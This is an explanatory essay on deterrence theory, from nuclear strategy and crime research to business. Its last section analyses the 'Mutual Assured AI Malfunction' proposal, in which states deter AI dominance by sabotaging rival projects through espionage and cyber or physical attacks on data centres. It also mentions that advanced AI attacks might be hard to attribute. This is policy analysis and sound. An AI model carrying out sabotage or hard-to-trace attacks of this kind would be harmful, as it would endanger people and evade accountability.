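# Deterrence as a Mental Model, from Nuclear Strategy to AI Competition

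## What deterrence is and how nuclear strategists worked it out

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the action look too harmful to them or too likely to fail. The threat of prison can deter a burglar, and so can a good lock. Most of the theory comes from American strategists after 1945, who were trying to work out what armed forces were for once a single aircraft could destroy a city. According to the overview article *Deterrence theory*, most of the innovative work dates from the late 1940s to the mid-1960s. Since the end of the Cold War, scholars have applied the theory well beyond nuclear weapons.

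Nuclear deterrence theory began with Bernard Brodie's essay *Implications for Military Policy* (1946). Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped studying sea power and began work on *The Absolute Weapon*, the book in which the essay appeared. He wrote that the American military establishment had existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

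His reasoning began with the speed of atomic attack. TNT and incendiaries could already destroy a city as thoroughly as an atomic bomb, but only through a long campaign by a large air force. During that campaign the defender could improve its fighter aircraft, shelter its people and win or lose the war on the ground. Atomic bombs could do the same damage in hours. A country attacked that way might have no chance to mobilise, and a larger stock of bombs would not save its cities. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb concluded that it favoured aggressors, and J. Robert Oppenheimer said so in print.

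Brodie answered that Oppenheimer was right only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. An aggressor that feared retaliation would expect to suffer more destruction, even in victory, than any defeated nation in history, and no prize would be worth that. Retaliation did not have to be certain. It was enough that there was a good chance of it, or even that the aggressor believed there was: "The prediction is more important than the fact." Brodie concluded that American security policy first had to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack.

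He thought the bomb would make aggression more tempting to a state that could use it without fear of reprisal, so its existence alone would not keep the peace. He counted a secret monopoly, gained by cheating on an international ban, among the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also assumed that the victim of an attack would know whom to retaliate against. Because there were only two or three first-rank powers, he thought the opposite view almost too preposterous to answer.

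### Threats, force and defence

Thomas Schelling built a theory on the fact that a threat to retaliate does not physically stop a bomber. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the other side wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion uses the power to hurt, works only on someone who can choose, and is most successful when the harm is never inflicted. Schelling treats defence as a kind of brute force because it fends off an attack, and deterrence as coercion because it makes the enemy afraid to begin one. Prisons can serve either purpose. A government that locks people up to keep them off the streets measures success by how many it holds, while one that wants to frighten people out of crime measures it by how few it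 has to hold.

Schelling chose the word "compellence" for threats that demand action, to distinguish them from deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, he explains the difference with two cars. A driver who parks across a road is deterring, because he can sit still and leave the next driver to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car gone has a harder job, because he must go so fast that he cannot stop in time and only the other driver can prevent the crash. Compellence needs a deadline, or the target can put off complying forever. It also needs a stopping point, because "go back", unlike "stay where you are", leaves open how far. A demand that an opponent stop something already under way, such as a blockade or an occupation, is much like compellence even when the threatener calls it deterrence, because the opponent must visibly change course.

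The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished two forms of deterrence in 1959. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gain even if the action succeeded. Deterrence by denial makes success unlikely, so that trying is not worthwhile. Snyder was thinking of Europe, where troops on the ground could deny the Soviet Union territory and American nuclear weapons could punish it for taking any. Colonel Yamashita compares the two in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. An attacker can be fairly sure of meeting resistance and can estimate from public information how much damage it will do. Nuclear punishment would do far more damage, but the attacker may doubt that it will come, since the punisher would expect a nuclear reply.

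Snyder warned that the distinction between denial and punishment is not perfectly sharp. An army that cannot hold its ground may still deter an attacker by making conquest too bloody, in which case its defence serves as punishment.

### The calculation

All of this reasoning fits in one line. Let *q* be the chance that the action succeeds, *B* the gain if it does, *K* the cost of trying, *p* the chance that punishment follows and *P* the size of the punishment. An actor who compares expected gains with expected costs will proceed when

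*qB* > *K* + *pP*

If an attempt has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and costs 10, the expected gain is 90. With no prospect of punishment, the actor comes out 80 ahead and proceeds. Denial lowers *q*, the chance of success. To deter the attempt without punishment, defences must cut *q* from 90% to under 10%, so that the expected gain, 100*q*, falls below the cost. Punishment adds an expected penalty instead. A penalty of 1,000 outweighs the surplus of 80 once *p*, the chance of punishment, exceeds 8%.

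That gap makes nuclear threats attractive, and it illustrates Brodie's point about "a good chance" with numbers. If the penalty is enormous, the threat can deter even when the target thinks it is much less than 50% likely to be carried out. The two methods also reinforce each other. Defences that cut the chance of success to 50% would not deter the attack on their own, but they shrink the surplus to 40, so a 4% chance of the same punishment is then enough.

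Yamashita uses another version, from the political scientist Alexander George, in which the aggressor keeps its gain only if no retaliation comes: *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *C* is the aggressor's cost and *R* the damage from retaliation. With the figures above, George's threshold is about 9%, so the choice of formula matters much less than the inputs, which are all the target's own estimates. A threatener who misjudges what the target values, or how likely it thinks success is, will get the wrong answer. The formula also treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to a moderate loss of the same expected size, but leaders may weigh the two quite differently.

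The formula also assumes that the payoff of holding back is zero, which is true only if the target believes that nothing bad will happen to it if it holds back. Suppose it sees a chance *r* of suffering the same punishment anyway. Holding back is then worth −*rP*, and in the example the threat deters only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than eight percentage points. A target that puts the chance of punishment at 50% if it acts and 45% if it holds back will act. Raising the chance of punishment for acting does not help if the chance of punishment for holding back rises by as much.

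Strategists call the promise that keeps *r* low "assurance". In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it also implies "And if you stop I won't." In a nuclear standoff, a state that thinks its enemy is about to attack regardless has a strong reason to attack first. Assurance is easier to believe when a threat is meant to deter, because each day that the target holds back and nothing happens gives it more evidence that the promise will be kept. Someone who says "move back a mile" has a harder time proving that he will not then ask for a second mile.

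### Why anyone would believe the threat

Credibility, the target's belief that the threatener can and will carry out the threat, determines *p*. It is the hardest part of deterrence for nuclear powers. If Soviet troops had overrun West Germany, an American president who responded by launching nuclear missiles would have invited the destruction of American cities. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted the United States would fight for California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that it would fight for France.

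He began his answer by arguing that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the person making it. A pedestrian can stop a truck by walking out in front of it, even though he would be hurt far more than the driver in a collision, because the driver believes he will keep walking. The main question is therefore how to make the other side believe a threat.

One way to make a threat believable is to seem a little mad. Schelling's example was a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks about London with explosives in his coat and his hand on the detonator. The police leave him alone because they think he would use it. Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically". Schelling granted that such displays can work, but he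 doubted that a government that has to look responsible in everything else could keep one up. His own solution relied on arrangements that would bind even a sane government to its threats.

One such arrangement is to give up options. An army with a bridge behind it may retreat, and its enemy, expecting that, keeps advancing. Once the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to face soldiers who can only fight. The Western garrison in Berlin served the same purpose. Its 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and no American government could have watched that happen and done nothing. Their presence left the last decision with Moscow, which would have had to start a fight it knew Washington could not stay out of.

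Commitment can also rest on reputation. In 1955 Congress passed a resolution to defend Formosa, now Taiwan. Schelling read it as a deliberate move to make backing down more damaging, since abandoning the island after the vote would mean a great loss of prestige. Commitments also depend on one another, because a government that gives way in one place makes its commitments everywhere else less credible. He warned that if Congress passed such resolutions for every small territory, soon nobody would take them seriously.

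None of this quite makes it rational to choose nuclear war over losing Berlin. So Schelling added what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener promises only to start a process that might end in nuclear war. Fighting in Berlin could have led to reprisals and counter-reprisals, and eventually to events that neither government controlled. Suppose the defender would lose 100 if the city fell and 1,000 in a nuclear war. Choosing war would be absurd, but a 9% risk of war is an expected loss of only 90, which is less than the loss of the city. A 9% risk is also enough to deter the attacker in the earlier example, who is stopped by 8%. It can therefore be rational to risk a war that it would be irrational to choose. The threat works only if neither side can stop the process at will, because otherwise there would be no real risk of war.

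Frank Zagare argues in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that the classical theory contradicts itself. Its usual model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. On a scale from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), a state gets 4 if it presses its claim and the other yields, 3 if neither presses a claim, 2 if it yields and 1 if they fight. Because fighting is the worst outcome for both, no rational state would carry out a threat to fight. But that makes peace unstable, since each state could move from 3 to 4 by pressing its claim against a rival who would rationally yield. Zagare argues that to explain a long peace with this game, theorists must assume that leaders are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others.

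His alternative drops the fixed rankings. He calls a threat credible only if the threatener prefers fighting to conceding, and capable only if the target prefers the status quo to fighting. He also requires every player to choose rationally at every step, including steps they never reach. In the simplest game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger, if it meets resistance, decides whether to fight or back down. If both sides know each other's preferences, reasoning backwards from the last move gives the results below.

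| Facing resistance, the challenger would | The defender prefers | Challenger's view of the status quo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| back down | conceding to fighting | better than backing down | No demand: the defender can safely resist, so deterrence holds |
| fight | conceding to fighting | better than fighting | Demand: the defender gives way |
| fight | fighting to conceding | better than fighting | No demand: deterrence holds |
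| fight | fighting to conceding | worse than fighting | Demand, and then war |

Surprisingly, deterrence holds in the top row even though neither side would fight, because the challenger's threat is empty. In the bottom row, the defender's threat is fully credible, but deterrence fails because the challenger prefers war to the status quo. Zagare criticizes classical theorists for focusing on the defender's resolve and paying too little attention to how badly the challenger wanted change.

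The complaint about neglect is fair, but the charge of contradiction applies more to the simple game of Chicken than to Schelling. Burning bridges and making public pledges can change a government's preferences, so that one that would have preferred to concede now prefers to fight. Schelling wrote that governments give up options "to adopt those intentions" as well as to display them. But neither man can point to a loss of prestige so large that a sane government would accept national destruction to avoid it. Threats on that scale have to rely on chance, or on the case Brodie started from, in which the enemy has already destroyed most of what restraint could have saved. Few people doubt that the victim would then want to hit back, but it might no longer be able to.

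### Striking second

In the 1950s many people assumed that if both sides had hydrogen bombs, neither would dare to attack, and the exact number of weapons hardly mattered. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) examined this claim in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an analysis for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force. He calculated that even in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack aimed at it.

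Wohlstetter concluded that a weapon deters a surprise attack only if it can be fired after one. This ability is called second-strike capability, and he listed six requirements for it. The force has to run safely and affordably through years of peacetime. It must then survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can study all six requirements, target the one the defender meets least well, and choose when to strike. Adding bombers does not help if they sit on the same runway. President Kennedy used the same test in his 1961 budget message, quoted in an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), when he defined an adequate deterrent by whether enough retaliatory forces could "survive a first strike" and get through to their targets.

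When both sides have such forces, neither gains by striking first, a condition strategists call strategic stability. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour 2000) describes a model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito that shows how this stability depends on the weapons each side has. As an invented example, suppose each side has 200 missiles, a missile fired first destroys an enemy missile four times in five, and neither government will accept 20 warheads landing on its cities. A surprise attack leaves the victim with 40 missiles, twice what it needs to deter the attack, so neither side strikes. If both arsenals are cut to 50, only ten missiles survive a first strike, too few to deter an attack, and each government has a reason to attack before the other does. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can start a war that neither side wanted.

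The model implies that deep disarmament can be dangerous if it stops short of zero, and that equal arsenals can be dangerous too. Many Cold War strategists accepted these odd consequences. In the earlier example of 200 missiles each, if every missile carried three accurate warheads, an attacker could aim three at each target, and only one or two of the victim's missiles would survive. Zagare and Kilgour report that most classical theorists opposed multiple warheads and more accurate missiles for this reason, but tolerated arms races that only added to the total.

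Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. Two governments can end up in this condition without choosing it. Many strategists credited MAD with keeping the superpowers from war, though Zagare and Kilgour dispute this. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel freer to start a smaller one, a problem known as the stability-instability paradox. Yamashita traces NATO's worries to this paradox, because the more secure the Soviet second strike became, the less Europeans could count on American missiles to deter an invasion by tanks.

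The same logic turned missile defence into a threat, even though it seems harmless. In the example with 200 single-warhead missiles on each side, suppose one country has a shield that stops three in four incoming missiles. If it strikes first and 40 of its rival's missiles survive, only ten would get through, half the number needed to deter it. Against a full attack by 200 missiles, the shield would do little, since 50 would still land. Because the shield is most useful against retaliation weakened by a first strike, the rival has reason to see it as preparation for one. The rival can respond by building more missiles or, in a crisis, by firing before it loses the chance.

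The United States and the Soviet Union acted on this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Each agreed not to build a nationwide missile defence and to have no more than two defence sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. This left most of each country's population exposed, which reassured the other side, because a country open to retaliation had little to gain from striking first. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller missile forces.

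## Deterrence as a general mental model, and the evidence that it works

Popular writers on decision-making have taken deterrence out of nuclear strategy and offered it as a tool for everyday use. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and Lauren McCann, a statistician, include it in their book *Super Thinking* (2019). They define a mental model as a recurring concept that gives someone a quick picture of a situation and applies again in similar ones (quoted in Sloww's *30 Mental Models from Super Thinking*). Every discipline has its own models, and some are useful well outside it. For example, an unforced error in tennis is a mistake not caused by the opponent's skill, and Weinberg and McCann apply the term to a baker who uses a tablespoon instead of a teaspoon (opening chapter, on Barnes & Noble's *Super Thinking* page).

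*Super Thinking* covers deterrence in its seventh chapter, "Dealing with Conflict". The blogger Samuel Thomas Davies quotes the chapter's closing advice, which is to avoid direct conflict because its outcome is uncertain, and "If diplomacy fails, consider deterrence and containment strategies." The advice also mentions wars of attrition, guerrilla warfare for the weaker side, and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. A summary by Paul Minors defines deterrence as "using a threat to prevent an action by an adversary". Shortform's guide to the book pairs it with the carrot and the stick, and gives the example of parents who threaten to ground a child for sneaking out.

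That explanation covers punishment but not denial, such as a parent locking the window instead of making a threat. It also omits assurance that the teenager won't be punished for obeying. A teenager who expects to be grounded either way has little reason to stay home.

Weinberg and McCann have a separate entry for the "chilling effect", in which a threat of retaliation changes behaviour. Their example is people who learned that their governments were watching them and stopped reading articles that might get them into trouble. This is also deterrence, but it can stop people from doing lawful things.

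The book also advises readers to list the assumptions behind a plan and test the ones that matter most and seem least certain. Deterrence assumes that the target will notice the threat, believe it, weigh it against the gain and see it as a further reason not to act.

### A price war as mutual destruction

Farnam Street's *Mutually Assured Destruction*, an article on a website about decision-making, extends MAD to business and private life. It suggests that managers should look for markets where all the competitors are similar and ask what a price war would do: "could we destroy our competitor? Would they destroy us?" The model can be useful even when the harm would fall short of destruction.

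Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each fills 100 tanks a week and earns $4 on each, or $400 a week. If one cuts its price by $1 and takes all its rival's customers, it fills 200 tanks at $3 and earns $600. Once the rival matches the cut, they split the customers and earn $300 each. If the rival needs a week to respond, the price-cutter gains $200 once and then loses $100 every week, so by the fourth week it is behind. If the rival needs twelve weeks, the price-cutter gains $2,400 and takes almost six months to lose it. A price cut on a roadside sign is therefore much easier to deter than a secret discount to a few large customers, because the rival sees it sooner.

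The threat to match is also easy to believe, because a station earns $300 if it matches and nothing if it doesn't, whereas nuclear retaliation offers no such reward. But the standoff depends on the two stations having similar costs. If one could buy petrol for $3 a tank less, it could cut its price by $4, still earn $3 a tank, and wait for its rival to close. The standoff also makes customers pay a dollar more per tank.

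Farnam Street's other business example is companies with large patent portfolios that choose not to sue each other. Each sells products that might infringe the other's patents, so either could countersue. A company that owns patents but sells no products has little to fear from a countersuit, so the threat of one does not restrain it.

The article also describes trust as a kind of mutual destruction, such as when two businesses commit tax fraud together and either could report the other. That arrangement is stable only while reporting would ruin both. If prosecutors promise immunity to whoever confesses first, each partner has a reason to confess before the other does, much as a nuclear power has a reason to launch first when its missiles could not survive a first strike.

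### A fine that increased lateness

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a small fine for lateness in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). For 20 weeks, they counted the parents who collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3, for being more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six rose over the following weeks and settled at almost twice their earlier level, while there was no similar rise at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, lateness stayed high.

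The basic calculation predicts the opposite, because a fine adds a cost and leaves the benefit of being late unchanged. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine turned her extra time into something they could buy. If a parent would have paid 20 shekels to avoid the guilt, replacing it with a 10-shekel fine made lateness cheaper. They also suggest that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that even the worst consequence was mild.

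Either explanation fits the rise in lateness, though guilt explains more naturally why it persisted after the fine was removed. The experiment suggests that a small penalty can remove more deterrence than it adds. It does not suggest that large fines fail. Few parents would have paid 500 shekels for an extra quarter of an hour when a month of care cost about 1,400.

### Certainty and severity

Criminal lawyers coined the noun "deterrence", according to a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025). Much of the best evidence about deterrence still comes from crime, because people commit crimes often and courts carry out their threats every day. Durlauf and Nagin, an economist and a criminologist, reviewed the research and found substantial deterrent effects in a range of settings. The certainty of punishment had a large effect, but they found little evidence that harsher punishment did.

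After terrorists bombed a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. Because it chose the locations for reasons unrelated to car theft, this was almost an experiment on the effect of visible police. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, compared with unguarded ones. They found hardly any effect a block or two away.

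David Lee and Justin McCrary (2009) studied the effect of punishment severity in Florida, where offenders face much longer sentences from the day they turn 18. If long sentences deterred strongly, arrests should drop sharply at 18. The odds of committing a serious offence fell by only about 2%, and the margin of error excluded a fall of 11% or more.

The formula from the previous section does not predict this difference, because a 10% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of two years both come to one expected year. The economist Gary Becker built his theory of crime on such calculations. In *Thinking About Punishment*, Kleiman (2014) argues that the theory was wrong and that the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria was right to prefer swift and certain punishment to severe punishment.

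One reason is impatience. Suppose an offender cares half as much about each year in prison as about the year before. Ten years then feel like about two, and two years feel like one and a half. The 10% chance of the long sentence counts as 0.2 years, and the 50% chance of the short one as 0.75. Many people also prefer a small chance of a large loss to a large chance of a moderate one. And offenders respond to the chance of punishment as they see it, so they are more likely to notice a policeman on the corner than to know the sentencing laws. An economist can include all this in the formula, but only with evidence about how offenders think.

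Some of the effect may also come from denial. A policeman standing beside a car makes arrest more likely, but also makes the car harder to steal. The Buenos Aires study cannot separate these two effects.

Certain punishment does not always deter crime either. In Hawaii, a court began giving probationers frequent random drug tests and a few days in jail for every violation. Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported in 2009 that 21% of those in the programme were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of a randomly chosen comparison group. A later trial of the same approach, with about 1,500 probationers in four other states, found no significant reduction in arrests.

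David Anderson interviewed prisoners and concluded that few offenders weigh the risk of capture or the length of the sentence. His article's title refers to pickpockets who worked the crowd at a pickpocket's hanging. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, agrees that differences in sentence length almost never deter people, except when police or eyewitnesses are nearby. But prisoners are a poor sample for testing deterrence, because they don't include the people whom the threat of prison deterred.

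### What the nuclear record can prove

The same difficulty is much worse with nuclear weapons. A column published by INFORMS (2017), an association of operations researchers, describes deterrence data as censored, because they arrive only when deterrence fails. An analyst could count every day without war as a success, or count only the crises in which war seemed close. The first method counts days when nobody wanted to attack as successes, and the second requires knowing how close war really was.

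Demands are easier to study, because researchers can see whether the target gives in. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined just over 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something under threat of force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in about a fifth of their attempts and other states in about a third. After adding statistical controls, they still found no sign that nuclear weapons helped. They argue that a nuclear threat over a limited prize is hard to believe, because the harm to the threatening state from using the weapons would far outweigh the value of the prize.

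In the same year, Matthew Kroenig found that in 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. His results differ from the others but do not directly contradict them, because those aims could include defending what a state already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data concern compellence, which Schelling expected to be harder than deterrence. Nuclear weapons could be poor at extracting concessions and still be very good at preventing an invasion.

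Farnam Street says MAD "probably" prevented serious conflict between the superpowers. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were not needed to prevent it. He wrote that both superpowers were broadly content with their position after the Second World War, and that Soviet leaders preferred subversion and revolution to a direct attack on the West. Both sides also remembered what the war had been like and knew that American industry could produce another enormous army. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor and a fiftieth-floor window, where the lower height is already enough to deter people.

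*Deterrence and Cold War* describes some critics who go further. They argue that new weapons convinced each superpower of the other's hostility and sometimes provoked the aggression they were supposed to prevent, so the peace lasted in spite of deterrence.

Those who credit nuclear weapons reply that the weapons make leaders unusually cautious. *Grand strategy Deterrence* (2025), from the American think tank Defense Priorities, argues that nuclear-armed states also avoid conventional war because it might escalate. Robert Jervis answered Mueller in 1988 that a leader who starts a conventional war can hope to win quickly and with few losses, as Germany did against France in 1940, but no leader can hope for that in an all-out nuclear war. Memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second, though Mueller replies that those memories restrained almost everyone except Hitler.

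Jervis is more convincing about what happens when a leader is tempted to gamble, and Mueller about how seldom Soviet leaders were tempted to invade western Europe. The wider record gives some support to the claim that nuclear weapons make states cautious, but not to the claim that nuclear states never fight. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and more than a thousand people died. India did, however, keep its forces on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir.

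Theories of the kind Kenneth Waltz made famous hold that equal power and a very high cost of war together almost guarantee peace. Zagare points out that theorists added the cost of war after evidence accumulated that both world wars had broken out between roughly equal sides. The revised theory fits the Cold War, but that is nearly the only case available to test it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the superpowers would have had a 4% chance of war each year without nuclear weapons, and that the weapons reduced it to 0.1%. Eighty years of peace would then have had about a 4% chance without the weapons and a 92% chance with them, which would be strong evidence in their favour. But if the yearly chance without them was only 1%, as Mueller's argument might suggest, eighty years of peace had a 45% chance anyway, and would be only about twice as likely with the weapons. The two sides disagree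 mainly about how likely war would have been without nuclear weapons, and eighty years without a war cannot settle that.

Eighty years is also too short to show that the remaining risk is small. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 3% each year, there would be about a 9% chance of going eighty years without one.

Deterrence can fail without anyone deciding to attack. On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and established within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described the incident in a report on false alerts the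 following year.

The checks worked, which is somewhat reassuring. But neither government's intentions caused the incident, so a more frightening threat would not have prevented it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, which opposes nuclear weapons, argues in its essay *The Extortionist's Doctrine* that even rational leaders cannot guarantee that deterrence will prevent a catastrophe, and accidents are the best support for that argument.

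### When the model transfers

Deterrence transfers most easily to situations in which the threatener can carry out the threat without serious harm to itself. A petrol station is better off matching a rival's price cut, and a court risks little by jailing a thief. When retaliation would ruin the threatener, it needs another way to make the threat credible, such as the commitments Schelling described.

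*Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a post about one of Schelling's books, observes that four successful threats give the target no new evidence that the fifth is serious, because the threatener never had to carry out any of them. Courts don't have this problem, because enough people ignore their threats that everyone else can see the consequences.

The threatener also has to detect the action and identify who took it while a response still matters. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation was enough to deter, so deterrence doesn't need the perfect accuracy that Farnam Street asks for on both points. But a target that expects to stay hidden long enough to keep its gains has little reason to hold back.

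Deterrence depends heavily on how the target makes decisions. In *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, a researcher explains that errors of judgement tend to be systematic. If they were random, some people would underrate a threat and others would overrate it, and the errors might roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out among pickpockets who all think they are too skilled to be caught. Deterrence also depends on what already restrains the target. The Haifa parents became less punctual once a fine replaced guilt.

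Finally, how much failure is acceptable depends on the situation. An author at Realist Revolt argues that because the death penalty fails to stop some murderers, nobody should expect nuclear threats to work every time. The comparison is loose, since a murderer may act in a rage while a government usually has advisers and time to think, but nuclear deterrence does have to meet a higher standard. Police who prevent three-quarters of car thefts are doing very well, and they can use the remaining thefts to decide where to patrol. A nuclear power can't rely on learning from its failures, because the first one might destroy it.

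## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: the proposal, the motive and the means

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) applies deterrence to the race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation can stop it from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and call an attack that disables a rival's AI project a maiming attack.

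Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at MAIM after rejecting three other strategies. A hands-off strategy would let companies build and publish any model and sell AI chips to anyone who could pay, including adversaries. Its supporters think AI helps defenders more than attackers, but Hendrycks and colleagues disagree in the case of biological weapons and attacks on power and water systems. Under a voluntary moratorium, every major power would stop developing AI once its models could do something dangerous, such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. The monopoly strategy is a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed one to Congress in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues answer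 that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would not wait quietly for the project to succeed or run out of control.

Under both MAIM and the moratorium, the great powers would stop short of the same danger. MAIM adds force because "Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will break any treaty that lacks it. The wider strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically.

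### The ladder and the measures for stability

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rival is building. The next rungs are covert sabotage that could pass for ordinary technical trouble, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung is wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

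They do not expect this standoff to remain stable on its own. They want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Better cyberattacks would give states an alternative to missiles. Large data centres should stand far from cities, as missile silos do, so that an attack on one is less likely to harm residents. Inspections would help a government tell a threatening project from a data centre that runs chatbots. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing trade secrets.

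Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, an idea they take from the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. The stalemate, which would not last for decades, would give states time to build up inspections and eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

### A prediction and a recommendation

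The proposal predicts that states will sabotage any rival that gets too close to superintelligence, and it advises states to keep their own AI projects open to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM is already the default, and they deny advocating attacks, just as analysts of MAD were not advocating nuclear war. But they also advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell which claim the MAIM paper is making. A defender of MAIM concedes in a comment under the article that the paper could have been clearer. The commenter takes the claim to be that large AI projects happen to be easy to watch and cripple, and that states should work to keep them that way as the technology changes.

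One of these claims can be true without the other. Rules for sabotage might prevent a war if states would sabotage one another anyway, but advice to prepare for it could create a new danger if they would not.

There are precedents for the prediction that states "will not sit by quietly". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany was at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases involving larger powers. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the United States held back and the other country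 got the bomb, which counts against the prediction.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, there had been no visible sabotage of AI projects, or even threats of it. A defender of MAIM could answer that no project had come close enough to superintelligence, and that covert sabotage is hard to see. Both answers are reasonable, but they leave the claim that MAIM is the default untested.

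### Prevention instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a counterpart to MAD that would exist alongside it. In both, each side remains vulnerable to the other. But under MAD, a state threatens to destroy a country that has attacked it, while under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because a government that expects its project to fail gives it up. It becomes deterrence by punishment only at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens targets unrelated to AI.

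| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Action to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Threat | Destruction of the attacker's country | Sabotage of the project |
| When the threatener acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Why the target holds back | Even a successful attack would cost too much | The project would probably fail |
| What stays exposed | Cities | AI projects |

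Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that made MAD work and find most of them missing or doubtful in MAIM. The victim of a nuclear attack knows who launched it, and can be confident that enough of its own weapons will survive and reach their targets. An attack by advanced AI might imitate another country's methods or come from a swarm of systems with no clear operator. It might also leave the victim unable to respond.

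Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution. A state sabotages a project because it sees a threat coming, as the United States has done with Iran's nuclear programme, and it can do so without having been attacked first. The target doesn't have to know who the saboteur is, because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged already has a reason not to start it.

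The reply is right about the basic logic, since a good lock deters burglars without retaliating. But Hendrycks and colleagues had encouraged the confusion by writing in their conclusion that a state seeking a monopoly "can expect a retaliatory response". Attribution also still matters to the escalation ladder, because sabotage that passes for a technical fault may slow a project but gives no warning, and a government that cannot identify the saboteur does not know whose demands to meet.

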